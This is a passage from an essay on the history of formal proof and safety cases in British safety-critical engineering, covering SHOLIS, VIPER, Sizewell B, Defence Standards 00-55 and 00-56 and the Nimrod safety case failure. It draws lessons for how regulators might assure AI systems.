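The proof did not cover the compiler either. Praxis chose a commercial one in the hope that other users had already run into its bugs. The team found one bug, in the compiler's optimiser, and switched the optimiser off. To recover the lost speed, they also turned off Ada's run-time error checks. This was reasonable because the proofs had shown that those errors could not occur, but if a proof was wrong, the checks would no longer be there to catch the error. The compiler also once reserved a large block of memory while the program was running, which SPARK's rules are meant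 to prevent. An engineer who could read machine code had to write a script to look for other cases.

To estimate timing, the team counted the statements each procedure might execute and assumed they ran at a constant speed. King and colleagues call this estimate crude, and they backed it up with tests.

System validation testing exposed 21.5% of the faults, more than any other phase in the table, and those faults often came from the requirements or from mistakes in turning them into Z. More code proof would not have helped with those. The wind alarm's problem thus arose in a real system, even though the Ministry of Defence had a fairly clear idea of what a safe landing was.

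SHOLIS was also well suited to proof because it was a single program on a single processor. King and colleagues doubt they could have done as much with a heavily distributed system. Praxis planned for proof from the start. Chapman describes another SIL4 project that generated its code automatically and tried to convert it to SPARK after testing. The conversion forced late changes to the code, progress slowed, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements. The retrospective verification at Sizewell B ran into a similar difficulty.

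### Whether the software got better

Nobody built a second SHOLIS without formal methods, so we can't tell from its records whether formal methods gave users a better system. CDIS, an air traffic information system that Praxis delivered in 1992 for controllers in London, comes closer to such a comparison because Praxis designed some of its modules formally and others informally. Praxis gave outside researchers its records of faults and fixes. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) analysed them in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, and Finney's (1998) doctoral thesis, *The Application of Software Metrics to the area of Formal Specification*, sets out the figures.

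Before delivery, the formally and informally designed code differed little. Fault reports led to 19.6 changes per thousand lines in the formal code and 21.0 in the informal code. Unit testers found 0.46 faults per formally designed module and 0.70 per informally designed one. The gap widened after delivery. By June 1994, the formal code had needed 0.58 changes per thousand lines, against 1.61 for the informal code.

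That result may not be due to formal design, because Praxis had used it mainly on the critical modules and given those to its best developers. The informally designed modules also included the user interface, where faults are easy to see on the screen. Finney reports that the study found no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produced better code, but it did find that formal specification led to simpler code that was easier to test. Its recipe for high reliability was to combine formal specification, code inspection and thorough testing.

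A comparison between modules could easily have missed the main benefit. The researchers found the code unusually simple throughout, even in the informally designed modules, and thought this was probably a result of the formal specification. If so, both groups of modules benefited. CDIS as a whole needed about one change per thousand lines after delivery, while Finney quotes figures from 1.4 to 30 for other projects. This comparison with other projects is encouraging but rough, because companies count faults differently.

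Praxis proved very little about CDIS. The exception was the networking software, where engineers attempted some proofs and found a fault in how simultaneous processes interacted. According to Finney, testing would not have revealed it.

Finney is more critical of the evidence from CICS, the IBM product that engineers partly specified in Z. IBM reported that, in its first eight months, the code from the Z specifications had about 2.5 times fewer problems than the other code. But much of the other code was old and in heavy use, so customers were bound to report more problems with it. Finney calls CICS a valuable but flawed case study.

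British Aerospace ran something more like an experiment. Two separate teams built the same small device, which stops classified messages from reaching the wrong network. One team used the company's normal methods, and the other added formal specification after a week's training. The engineer who wrote the formal specification put about 60 questions to the customer, compared with about 40 from the engineer on the other team. Most of the difference came from questions about data and exceptional conditions. By asking its questions, the formal team found a condition that the requirements had left out. The conventional team did not discover the omission until its finished code failed tests that the formal team had written.

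Each side had one engineer at that stage, so talent or luck could explain the result. But like the CDIS result, it points to specification as the cause. Neither project provides much evidence about proof. The strongest evidence for proof is still the 50 faults that the SHOLIS engineers found with hand-written proofs after two teams had reviewed the text. For a ministry able to demand only part of what the 1991 standard required, a formal specification with hand proofs about it would have been a good choice.

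### The chip that was sold as proved

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence research laboratory at Malvern, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses such as aircraft and nuclear plants. The designers kept the chip simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made it stop if it detected an internal error. In *The Viper microprocessor*, Dettmer (1986) welcomed it as a major advance in using mathematics to verify a logic design.

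The designers meant to connect four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the one before:

1. The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and the main registers, which are the chip's small internal stores.
2. The major-state model breaks each instruction into a sequence of events.
3. The block model shows the working units, such as the one that does arithmetic, and the connections between them.
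4. The gate-level design gives the circuit's individual logic gates.

A complete proof would have shown that each description correctly implements the one above it. Cohn did the formal proofs at Cambridge under a subcontract from the laboratory, using a theorem-proving program called HOL. Cohn's paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains how far the work got.

Cohn proved that the major-state model matches the top-level specification. But both descriptions use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not show that the chip adds correctly. For the block model, Cohn worked out the effect of every instruction, in several million inference steps, but did not finish comparing the results with the top-level specification. As far as Cohn knew, nobody had done any formal proof at or near gate level. Clive Pygott, one of the designers, had checked the gates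 with a simulation method called intelligent exhaustion. Because the top-level specification did not cover what happens when an operator resets the chip, no proof against it could show that VIPER resets properly.

Cohn also found minor errors in the top-level specification and the major-state model. The manufactured chips did not seem to have these errors, which suggested that the manufacturers had worked from different documents. They had started making chips before Cohn began work on the major-state model, so the proofs were about descriptions that were only informally connected to the chips. Cohn made a similar mistake, swapping the names of two lines when translating a diagram into logic. The wrong version gave plausible results, and Cohn found the mistake later, by chance.

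None of this appeared in the advertisements. Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for VIPER, promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it" in a 1987 brochure. The registration form for a 1988 symposium at the Malvern laboratory included the same claim. Another firm, Cambridge Consultants, stated in promotional material that the gate-level design had been "proven to conform" to the specification. Cohn was willing to treat the first claim as loose wording, but wrote that Cambridge Consultants' claim could be called false, depending on the meaning of "proven".

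In *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*, outside reviewers Brock and Hunt (1991) recognised the great effort behind the project but likewise found too little evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct. That same year Charter Technologies, a ministry licensee, sued the ministry for misrepresenting the chip as proved, a claim Charter had passed on to its own customers. The company went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what "proved" meant.

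MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. The designers' side has some merit, because an engineer can reasonably call a method a proof if it covers every case that matters, just as trying all 151 readings would have settled the matter for the wind alarm. Cohn required a proof to be a sequence of valid steps in an explicit logic. By that standard, most of the 150 Z proofs for SHOLIS were not formal proofs, although Z proof had the best yield of any phase in the project.

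The laboratory became more careful in its claims. Pygott's *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL* (1990) describes the specification as the starting point for a chain of proofs "in an attempt to" show that several implementations were correct. Finney notes that the formal verification was very expensive and that the laboratory did not repeat it for VIPER 2.

The same confusion can still arise with much better tools. In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced a joint project to use the proof assistant Lean to formally verify all the core "chips", or components, of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual processor that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The following May, after a bug, *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explained that the verification had established only some strong security properties for certain parts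 of the system.

### Putting "proved" into a law

An accurate claim about SHOLIS is that its safety-critical code, whenever it finishes running, meets conditions that engineers translated by hand from a Z specification. At the top level they proved only selected properties, and they left out rounding errors. The claim also depends on the device drivers, the compiler and the processor working properly. "SHOLIS has been proved safe" is easier to remember, but a buyer who knew only that version would have no reason to test the drivers.

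If a law required AI systems to be "proved safe", a developer could claim to comply by proving something true but minor about a simplified model of the system. Regulators could respond by defining proof strictly, as Cohn did, but what a theorem covers matters more than how it is proved. A strict definition would have excluded the hand proofs that were so useful in SHOLIS and accepted the VIPER proof, which did not cover arithmetic.

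A better rule would make developers publish the theorem itself. Cohn wanted every claim of verification to state which features it left out, how detailed the descriptions were, and what it assumed about normal operation. A law could require the same, along with evidence that the product sold is the one that was verified. For software, that means the exact version that customers run.

Cohn also discussed a standard format for proofs, so that one site could mechanically check another's proofs. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding it. Anyone with the tools could already check the SPARK proofs for SHOLIS by replaying them. The independent team at Praxis reviewed those proofs and a sample of the Z proofs, and found only typographical errors in the sample. According to King and colleagues, the customer did not inspect any of the proofs. A regulator could leave the replaying to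 software, but it would still need to employ people who can read a theorem and notice that it doesn't mention the drivers.

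## Sizewell B: proving software that was not built to be proved

Praxis planned SHOLIS for proof before writing any code. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, a regulator demanded proof of software that the American company Westinghouse had developed without a formal specification.

Sizewell B has generated electricity since February 1995 and is Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025). It was the first British reactor whose primary protection system ran on software. If a signal such as coolant temperature passes its limit, the system drops control rods into the core to stop the reaction and starts the pumps and valves that deal with the consequences. Four channels run identical copies of the software, so a mistake in its design would affect all four at once.

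Jones and Thomas report that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, decided that this software needed formal verification. No general rule required it. In June 1989 an MP asked whether the government would extend Defence Standard 00-55 to the reactor. The minister replied that the electricity generating board could decide for itself and that the inspectorate would consider its decision as part of the safety case (Hansard, 6 June 1989). By then, verification had been under way for five months. British nuclear regulation lets the operator propose how to show that a plant is safe, so in principle nobody was prescribing a method, but an operator has little choice when its regulator thinks proof is necessary.

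### Working backwards from the code

Westinghouse had described the software in two English documents, one giving high-level requirements and the other a more detailed design. The program itself had about 100,000 lines, mostly in an Intel language called PL/M-86. To compare the program with the documents, the British team had to:

1. translate both documents by hand into a mathematical specification
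2. write a translator to turn the PL/M-86 code into the language accepted by MALPAS, a static analysis tool
3. give each component a precondition and a postcondition, stating what must be true before and after it runs
4. use MALPAS to check the code against these conditions.

Both translations became part of the trusted base. An official study group on computers in nuclear safety warned in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) that translating code for such tools takes a long time and can introduce errors into the analysis. The group added that the tools needed great manual effort to handle even very simple concurrent processes. Westinghouse had also made the software highly configurable for reuse in future plants, which made it harder to analyse and understand.

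The third step was the most questionable. The analysts had to write the conditions bottom up from the code, according to Jones and Thomas, who cite Ward's *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (1993). Presumably the English documents didn't describe every component in enough detail for the analysts to derive the conditions from them.

The faulty wind alarm shows the danger. Suppose an analyst receives the program without a specification and writes one by describing what the program does: the siren is on when the reading is above 30, except at exactly 40. All three verification conditions are now true, because the analyst has copied the mistake into the specification. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the program matches a description of its own behaviour. A careful analyst might notice the odd exception at 40 while reading the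 code, but the proof would not reveal it, and such oddities are easier to miss in 100,000 lines than in three.

The Sizewell B analysis was only partly circular in this way, because the team could compare the code with the translated documents. If a component's true behaviour contradicted those documents, the analysts should have found the mismatch when they tried to prove that the components together did what the documents required. But the analysis would miss a mistake that appeared in both the documents and the code. It would also miss one that a translator introduced by using the code to interpret an ambiguous English sentence. Littlewood and colleagues considered requirements errors generally the most serious kind, and this analysis was poorly suited to catching them.

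### What the money bought

The MALPAS work ran from January 1989 to 1993. The team grew to more than 80 people, and the project cost £7 million, or about £70 per line of code.

Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* gives 250 person-years for the whole demonstration, including document reviews and testing, or one person-year for every 400 lines. Welbourne had worked for NNC, a company that helped with the review. Praxis spent one person-year on about every 740 executable statements of SHOLIS, including specifying, writing, proving and testing them. Lines and statements are different units, and the reactor's software was probably harder to check, but checking Westinghouse's program seems to have taken more work per line than building and proving SHOLIS.

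Jones and Thomas don't say how many faults the analysis found, so their account doesn't allow the kind of comparison that King and colleagues made for SHOLIS. Littlewood and colleagues, drawing partly on data from Sizewell, report that expert scrutiny can be very effective at finding faults in code but would probably miss some classes of fault, and that different review techniques seem to catch different types. This is a good argument for using several techniques, but it doesn't establish whether the mathematics was worth £7 million. The study group also urged the organisations involved to record their experience in detail while people still remembered it, which suggests that the organisations had not yet done so.

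Whatever the analysts found did not prevent approval. The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software was reliable enough for its part in the safety case. They also had evidence that the SHOLIS team lacked, because the regulator had required a demonstration that the machine code matched the source code. This reduced the need to trust the compiler.

Separate tests ran the software on real equipment. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme planned for the second half of 1992, in which a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates would exercise a representative set of the reactor's protection equipment. The results contributed to the assessors' agreement, but some other experts argued for further tests that reproduced the mix of emergencies expected in service, so that engineers could estimate the chance of failure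 directly.

This would have required little machine time. To be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure. At the average of five minutes a test, they would take 16 days of continuous running. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take 160 days.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the harder part is making the simulation faithful, because it has to generate each kind of emergency as often as it would really occur. Even so, testing could have supported a claim of one in 1,000, so the usual argument for proof, that nobody can test for long enough, did not apply. Proof could only add confidence in that figure. The study group found no agreed principle for deciding how much confidence was enough.

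### The backup without a computer

After all the analysis, the claim for the software was one failure per 1,000 demands. This was ten times weaker than the limit the inspectorate had been prepared to consider. In 1991 it had judged that software meeting all its special requirements might be credited with one failure per 10,000 demands. It considered one in 100,000 impracticable to demonstrate, partly because formal methods were not yet ready for industrial use.

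The reactor's secondary protection system, which uses no computers, had to meet a stricter figure of one failure per 10,000 demands. It protects against the more likely faults, while the primary system covers all the faults the designers planned for.

Welbourne gives rough numbers that show why the reactor needed both systems. Regulators typically want a release of radioactivity to happen less than once in a million years, but some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can occur up to ten times a year. For those faults, protection may fail at most once in ten million demands. Neither system is nearly that reliable on its own. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. For a fault expected only once in 1,000 years, the primary system alone would be enough.

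The calculation depends on the two systems failing independently, which is why the backup contains no software. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that a second, differently written program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten, because separate programs tend to fail on the same inputs. A hardwired system can be simple enough for engineers to plausibly claim that it has no design mistakes of certain kinds.

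The Independent reported that the British Computer Society had warned in an open letter that 100,000 lines of code were too many to be completely reliable, and had suggested upgrading the backup secondary system. The inspectorate replied that the letter raised no new safety issues, according to Hansard (1993). When Ford (1993), in *Sizewell B*, asked how the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made sure the plant was safe, its press officer also cited the secondary system, saying it would cut in if the primary system went so wrong that it raised the power.

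### Good production and independent checking

In October 1991 a minister told Parliament that the inspectorate wanted excellent production, an independent design assessment and comprehensive testing before it would let the software operate (Hansard). ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, develops this into a two-part principle.

The first part is production excellence, for which the developer has to show that it followed accepted standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The second is independent confidence building, in which people outside the supplier's organisation examine the finished software, preferably by different methods. Formal verification can contribute to either part, and at Sizewell B, MALPAS belonged to the second.

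More evidence of one kind may reduce how much the regulator wants of the other, but "both legs need to be sound". This is sensible because each kind has its own weakness. The SHOLIS team was skilled and careful and still produced about 330 faults, so a good process does not guarantee a good product. Independent checkers who find no faults may have missed some, and a badly run project leaves more faults for them to miss.

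Two of the guide's rules would be useful in a law on AI. If the production process has weaknesses, the developer must do extra work to compensate, and may not count the same work again as independent evidence. If independent checks expose many faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence. Without the second rule, an AI developer could patch each failure that an evaluator found and present the patched model as safe, even though the failures were evidence that there were probably others.

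According to Littlewood and colleagues, the buyer's independent assessment at Sizewell B took an effort comparable to the developer's own, while the defence sector tried to keep such assessment to perhaps a few percent of the development budget. The 1991 defence mandate had stricter written requirements about method, but the nuclear regulator got far more independent checking.

The guide still treats one failure per 10,000 demands as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, the same limit as in 1991. When the most important functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, the other should not. ONR accepts that better software engineering could justify a stronger claim, but it has not yet changed the general limit, despite three decades of progress in formal methods.

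### Planning the review before the design

In its own review, which Jones and Thomas quote, Nuclear Electric attributed the high cost of the MALPAS work largely to translating the specifications by hand. It concluded that, wherever possible, projects should consider during the design phase how they will review the software.

Canada had a similar experience earlier, at the Darlington plant near Toronto. Welbourne recounts that the regulator questioned the protection software when the work was well advanced. Engineers then had to rewrite the requirements in a formal notation, analyse the code and run about 10,000 simulated shutdowns. Littlewood and colleagues add that even after the plant began operating, the operator could not change the software because nobody could feasibly show that a change was harmless.

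British practice has since moved in the direction Nuclear Electric recommended. ONR now expects a plan for independent checks at the start of a project. While it was still assessing the reactor design used at Hinkley Point C, ONR asked whether MALPAS analysis was feasible and how much of the code it could cover. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering firm Atkins later won the contract for the analysis, which was to start with a trial and become the largest MALPAS proof so far.

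Part of this lesson applies to AI systems that developers train rather than write. Before training starts, a company can decide which safety claims it will have to support and agree what access independent assessors will have. It can also keep records of the data and the training process. ONR's guide notes that operators who buy ready-made devices need the manufacturer's cooperation, because outsiders can't run static analysis without the code. Assessors of an AI model would need similar cooperation.

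The lesson about specifications applies poorly to language models. Westinghouse could have written its two documents in a formal notation and avoided the translation. A company that trains a language model has no equivalent document describing how each component should behave. It chooses the data and the training objective, and the behaviour emerges from training. Analysts who worked bottom up from the finished network would get a description of what it computes, including its mistakes, but would have no detailed design to compare it with. Researchers can prove some properties of trained networks, but only after someone has stated those properties independently of the network.

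Designers of AI systems can still copy Sizewell B's backup. Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because they can behave unpredictably and are hard to validate. That advice is old, but designers who use a neural network can still apply it in part by giving the safety function to a small conventional program or a hardwired circuit, so that the safety case depends less on the network. This approach suits an AI system that controls a chemical plant, if engineers know which readings are dangerous and how to shut the plant down safely. It is much less useful for a general-purpose AI agent that sends emails and writes code, because a harmful email can look like an ordinary one and nobody knows how to write a rule that would trigger the shutdown.

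## The goal-based replacement and the return of 00-55

In December 2004 the Ministry of Defence completed a new version of 00-56, the companion to 00-55, and in April 2005 it declared 00-55 obsolete. Suppliers had to write a safety case, but they no longer had to specify or prove anything mathematically. They could choose their own evidence as long as they could defend it.

Hamilton (2005) explained the change in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, soon after the ministry released the new version, Issue 3, in January 2005. Hamilton stresses the benefit of flexibility, especially for systems that contain commercial off-the-shelf components, which manufacturers sell to many customers.

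Those products fitted 00-55 badly. A supplier that buys an operating system usually gets no formal specification with it, can't rewrite it in a language designed for proof, and may not be able to read its source code. To comply, the supplier would have had to attempt a retrospective verification like the one at Sizewell B, or write its own operating system. Under Issue 3 it could argue from tests, from the product's record elsewhere, or from a design that stays safe when the product fails.

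The change also brought defence procurement closer to the rest of British safety law. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, traces goal-based regulation to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Before the Act, each industry had its own rules, usually written by the authorities after accidents, that set a fixed solution for each known danger. Nobody had the resources to keep such rules up to date with technology, so the Act set out principles instead. It did not require safety cases, but they became common in high-risk industries. Regulations introduced in 1992 made them compulsory for offshore installations, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

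The ministry gave up the mandate because it excluded too many products and didn't match the way Britain regulated other dangerous things. Neither reason was that proof had failed, and SHOLIS had shown that proof could work.

The Ministry of Defence tidied the text in Issue 4, published in June 2007. Its mandatory part has only 18 pages and never mentions formal methods. The contractor must provide compelling evidence, which should be objective where possible, with more evidence for riskier, more complex or less familiar systems. The evidence must also be diverse, so that an error in one piece does not undermine the whole argument. The contractor must keep reducing each risk until the burden of reducing it further, including any loss of military capability, would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If data from service contradict the safety case, the contractor must investigate and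 correct the problem.

All of this is sensible, but most of it depends on somebody's judgement. According to the extract of the ministry's guidance volume in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the ultimate test of adequate evidence was whether the safety case gained acceptance. A supplier pricing the work two years earlier would have found that little help in estimating how much evidence to produce.

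Hamilton expected both suppliers and buyers to need new skills. Suppliers had needed people who could write proofs under the 1991 rule, but under the new one they needed people who could construct a safety argument, and the ministry needed people who could tell when to reject one.

### One claim, two kinds of evidence

Suppose the ministry wants a wind alarm, and the safety case includes the claim that the software turns on the siren whenever the wind reading exceeds 30 knots.

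One supplier writes the software and proves the claim. The assessor checks that the formal specification means the same as the English claim and reruns the proof in a checker, then asks which compiler produced the machine code and whether the installed version is the one the supplier proved. If these checks succeed, the claim has very strong support, but the assessor still doesn't know whether the sensor freezes.

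Another supplier offers a commercial alarm that 200 airfields have used for five years, with no report of a missed alarm. That is 8.76 million hours of operation. The 3/T rule for failure-free running puts the failure rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than about one in 2.9 million hours.

The assessor should not accept this figure, because the alarm can miss a strong wind only when there is one. If each airfield has 20 gales a year, the record covers 20,000 gales, and the upper bound is one missed alarm in about 6,700. If the manufacturer replaced the software halfway through, only 10,000 of those gales are evidence about the version on sale, and the bound weakens to one in about 3,300. Even that bound holds only if somebody at the airfield would have noticed a silent siren and reported it.

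The supplier adds laboratory tests, so the assessor looks at how the testers chose their readings. If the software contains the mistake at exactly 40 knots, the testers will find it only if they try 40. Service history may not reveal it either, because the wind speed passes through 40 quickly and the siren would be silent only for a moment.

The second supplier has evidence that the first lacks, from two hundred real sensors that have spent five winters outdoors. If ice often jammed them, somebody would probably have complained. This service record is better evidence than the proof about the program's surroundings, provided the new site resembles the old ones, though the proof is better evidence about the program itself. This is a good reason for the ministry's rule on diverse evidence. An assessor with only the second supplier's case would need to know how often helicopters land in gales,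 because one missed alarm in 3,300 might be tolerable at a site with a few landings a week but not on a busy ship.

### The guidance that didn't arrive

Most software is harder to assess than a siren, and assessors wanted help. According to Jolliffe, the expectation in 2005 was that 00-56 would provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software, but this "proved elusive despite a number of attempts".

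Part of the difficulty is that goals for software are hard to state. *Reasoning about Software Safety Integrity and Assurance* (Kelly, 2011) points out that one can sensibly argue that a whole system has an acceptably low probability of causing an accident. Allocating a share of that probability to the software is easy on paper, but reasoning about software failure in those terms is extremely difficult. A standards committee therefore can't just set a failure rate and leave suppliers to demonstrate it, and if it names techniques instead, it is prescribing methods again.

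The University of York tried to find an approach between the two. In August 2009 it completed the first issue of a "standard of best practice" for the ministry. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, described the standard the following year and reported that many projects felt the lack of guidance. One was the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe.

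Under the York guidance, an argument about software has to establish four things:

- *Validity.* The safety requirements for the software are complete and accurate.
- *Satisfaction.* The software meets them.
- *Traceability.* Each requirement can be followed back to a hazard and forward through the design to the code.
- *Quality.* The software has no basic faults, such as dividing by zero, and the developer has kept proper control of its versions.

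The wind alarm's proof deals with satisfaction and helps with quality. The frozen sensor is a problem of validity, which the supplier would have to address separately. The four headings improve on a general demand for compelling evidence because an assessor can go through them and see when one is empty.

The guidance also uses the term "assurance deficit" for any uncertainty or missing information that reduces confidence in a claim. Menon and colleagues regard such deficits as almost inevitable, so the supplier has to list them and justify each one it leaves open. It can justify a deficit by showing that the cost of closing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. With the commercial alarm, nobody knows whether airfields would have reported a silent siren. A few weeks of monitored operation at a windy site could settle much of that doubt cheaply, so the supplier would have no good reason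 to leave it open.

Managers then decide, with advice from safety experts, whether to continue, continue with specified extra work, repeat some steps, or stop and try to contain the problem. Stopping can end the project. Before managers approve an argument, they should check that the supplier has looked for evidence against it and assessed the effect of any it found. This is probably the most valuable criterion on the list, because a supplier who is paid to argue that a system is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't.

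However, the York team deliberately gave software developers no explicit guidance, because that would have conflicted with the goal-based approach. Managers could learn from the team's guidance how to judge a safety argument, but it didn't show programmers how to write safer code. Jolliffe reports that 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards years after it became obsolete. This suggests that many people still wanted a document with specific guidance on software, though download figures don't show who the readers were or how they used it.

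### Nimrod

The best-known British safety case, for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, is a bad one. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage, leaked into a bay and met a very hot air pipe, a danger that had existed for decades. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

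A safety case was supposed to find the hazard that led to the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases, a project team at the ministry completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The accident report's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

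The Military Aviation Authority's manual goes through the errors. Several were simple matters of fact:

- The safety case credited the bay with a fire detection and suppression system. It had neither.
- It described the hot pipe as being in use only when the engines started. Crews used it throughout the flight.
- It treated insulation as a protection against the heat. The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some sections.
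- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

If the last figure was meant as the rate for a whole aircraft, more than 3,400 Nimrods would have had to fly continuously to produce 30 leaks a year.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not disclose this when it handed over the work. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later classed the fatal hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the company's reports. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. Any of the people who flew and maintained Nimrods could have explained when the pipe was hot, but few of them knew that the safety case existed.

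Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had many of the same faults, and repeated the list in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). They were too long, sometimes because they had been padded to justify the invoice. Project teams gave the work to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors ignored the content and checked only that people had followed the process. Safety cases for old aircraft described the original design and ignored ageing. Worst of all, the people writing them argued that a system was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases several years earlier.

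Regulations of September 2002 required the Nimrod safety case, and most of the work was complete before Issue 3 appeared, so Nimrod was not a trial of the 2004 rule. The safety case was also written to justify an aircraft that had entered service in 1969, which is equivalent to retrospective verification and has the same weakness.

The old rule would not have helped either. The fatal errors concerned pipes and fuel. A mathematical argument could have been valid even if its trusted base included the false assumption that the bay had a fire suppression system, and someone would have had to inspect the bay to find that error.

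The independent checking failed too. Under Issue 4, the ministry alone decided whether a project had an independent safety auditor. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser is of little use if it hasn't read the documents.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them short, write them in-house and give front-line crews a major part in the work. He would have cut the definition in 00-56 to "reasonable confirmation" that somebody was managing the risks properly. *Nimrod Review* (2009), a statement from that December, reported that the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name didn't last, and the aviation authority's manual still uses "safety case" and the old definition. The manual also says that many safety cases had remained stores of evidence with no clear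 argument connecting it to the claim of safety.

### The case for safety cases

Haddon-Cave did not want to go back to prescribed methods. The 2017 speech calls safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management" when people use them properly. Tim Kelly of York had taken a similar view in a January 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which the manual summarises. Kelly describes traps such as the "apologetic" safety case, which a company writes after it has finished the design. By then the company has a strong reason not to find a serious problem, so it assembles whatever evidence exists and explains the problems away. Kelly also warns that the system needs people who can criticise safety cases as well as write them, and that organisations often neglect the critics.

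This diagnosis fits Nimrod well and implies that organisations should start early and employ better critics. But it leaves open whether they are likely to do either.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has raised a more fundamental objection, suggesting that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost. People who are asked to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and to overlook evidence that it isn't. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, accept in *Safety Cases* (2020) that this risk of confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms because these rest on false premises, such as the claim that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development.

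In a 2013 mailing-list thread called *Measurement + Control*, one defender replied that confirmation bias comes with any demonstration of safety. A company that follows a prescribed method can also convince itself that its product is safe, but if it writes down its reasons, other people can at least attack them. That seems right, provided someone else is available to examine the reasons and has time to do it. The same writer regretted that so many companies applied goal-based standards retrospectively, and conceded that complaining about improper use becomes "a weaker cry" each time it happens.

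If suppliers usually misuse safety cases, a government should take that misuse into account when deciding whether to require them. But it should judge 00-55 in the same way, by how suppliers got around it as well as by SHOLIS.

Measured results would be more useful than either argument, but there are hardly any. Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same effort. The main review relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Some researchers think companies would do better to follow detailed, prescriptive standards written for one kind of product. There is no good evidence for that either, because the effect of any safety activity is very hard to measure and no company will build the same system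 twice to compare methods. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, compared the two kinds of standard directly and could not settle whether the evidence favoured either. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) found some good practice, but also many safety cases that companies were not using effectively.

So nobody can say from data whether British military equipment became safer or more dangerous after 2005. But the ministry knew that people buying software wanted clearer instructions, and it acted on that.

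### 00-55 comes back without the proofs

The ministry reissued 00-55 in December 2014 because, as Jolliffe explains, it needed clarity and consistency when buying safety-related software. The new version did not restore the requirement for formal specification and proof. *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement organisation, DE&S, describes a standard with five objectives and a strategy of borrowing "open standards", which other industries had already developed. The companion standard, 00-56, stayed goal-based.

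A later issue added a sixth objective. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), published in February, explains how the present standard, Issue 5, applies to ordnance, munitions and explosives. In plain language, the supplier must:

1. define safety requirements that deal with the software's contribution to hazards
2. preserve the intent of those requirements while engineers break them down into more detailed ones
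3. show that the software meets them
4. identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including any that arises from data
5. provide as much confidence as the software's contribution to the risk demands
6. address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour.

The first three cover much the same ground as validity, traceability and satisfaction in the York guidance. None of the six names a technique.

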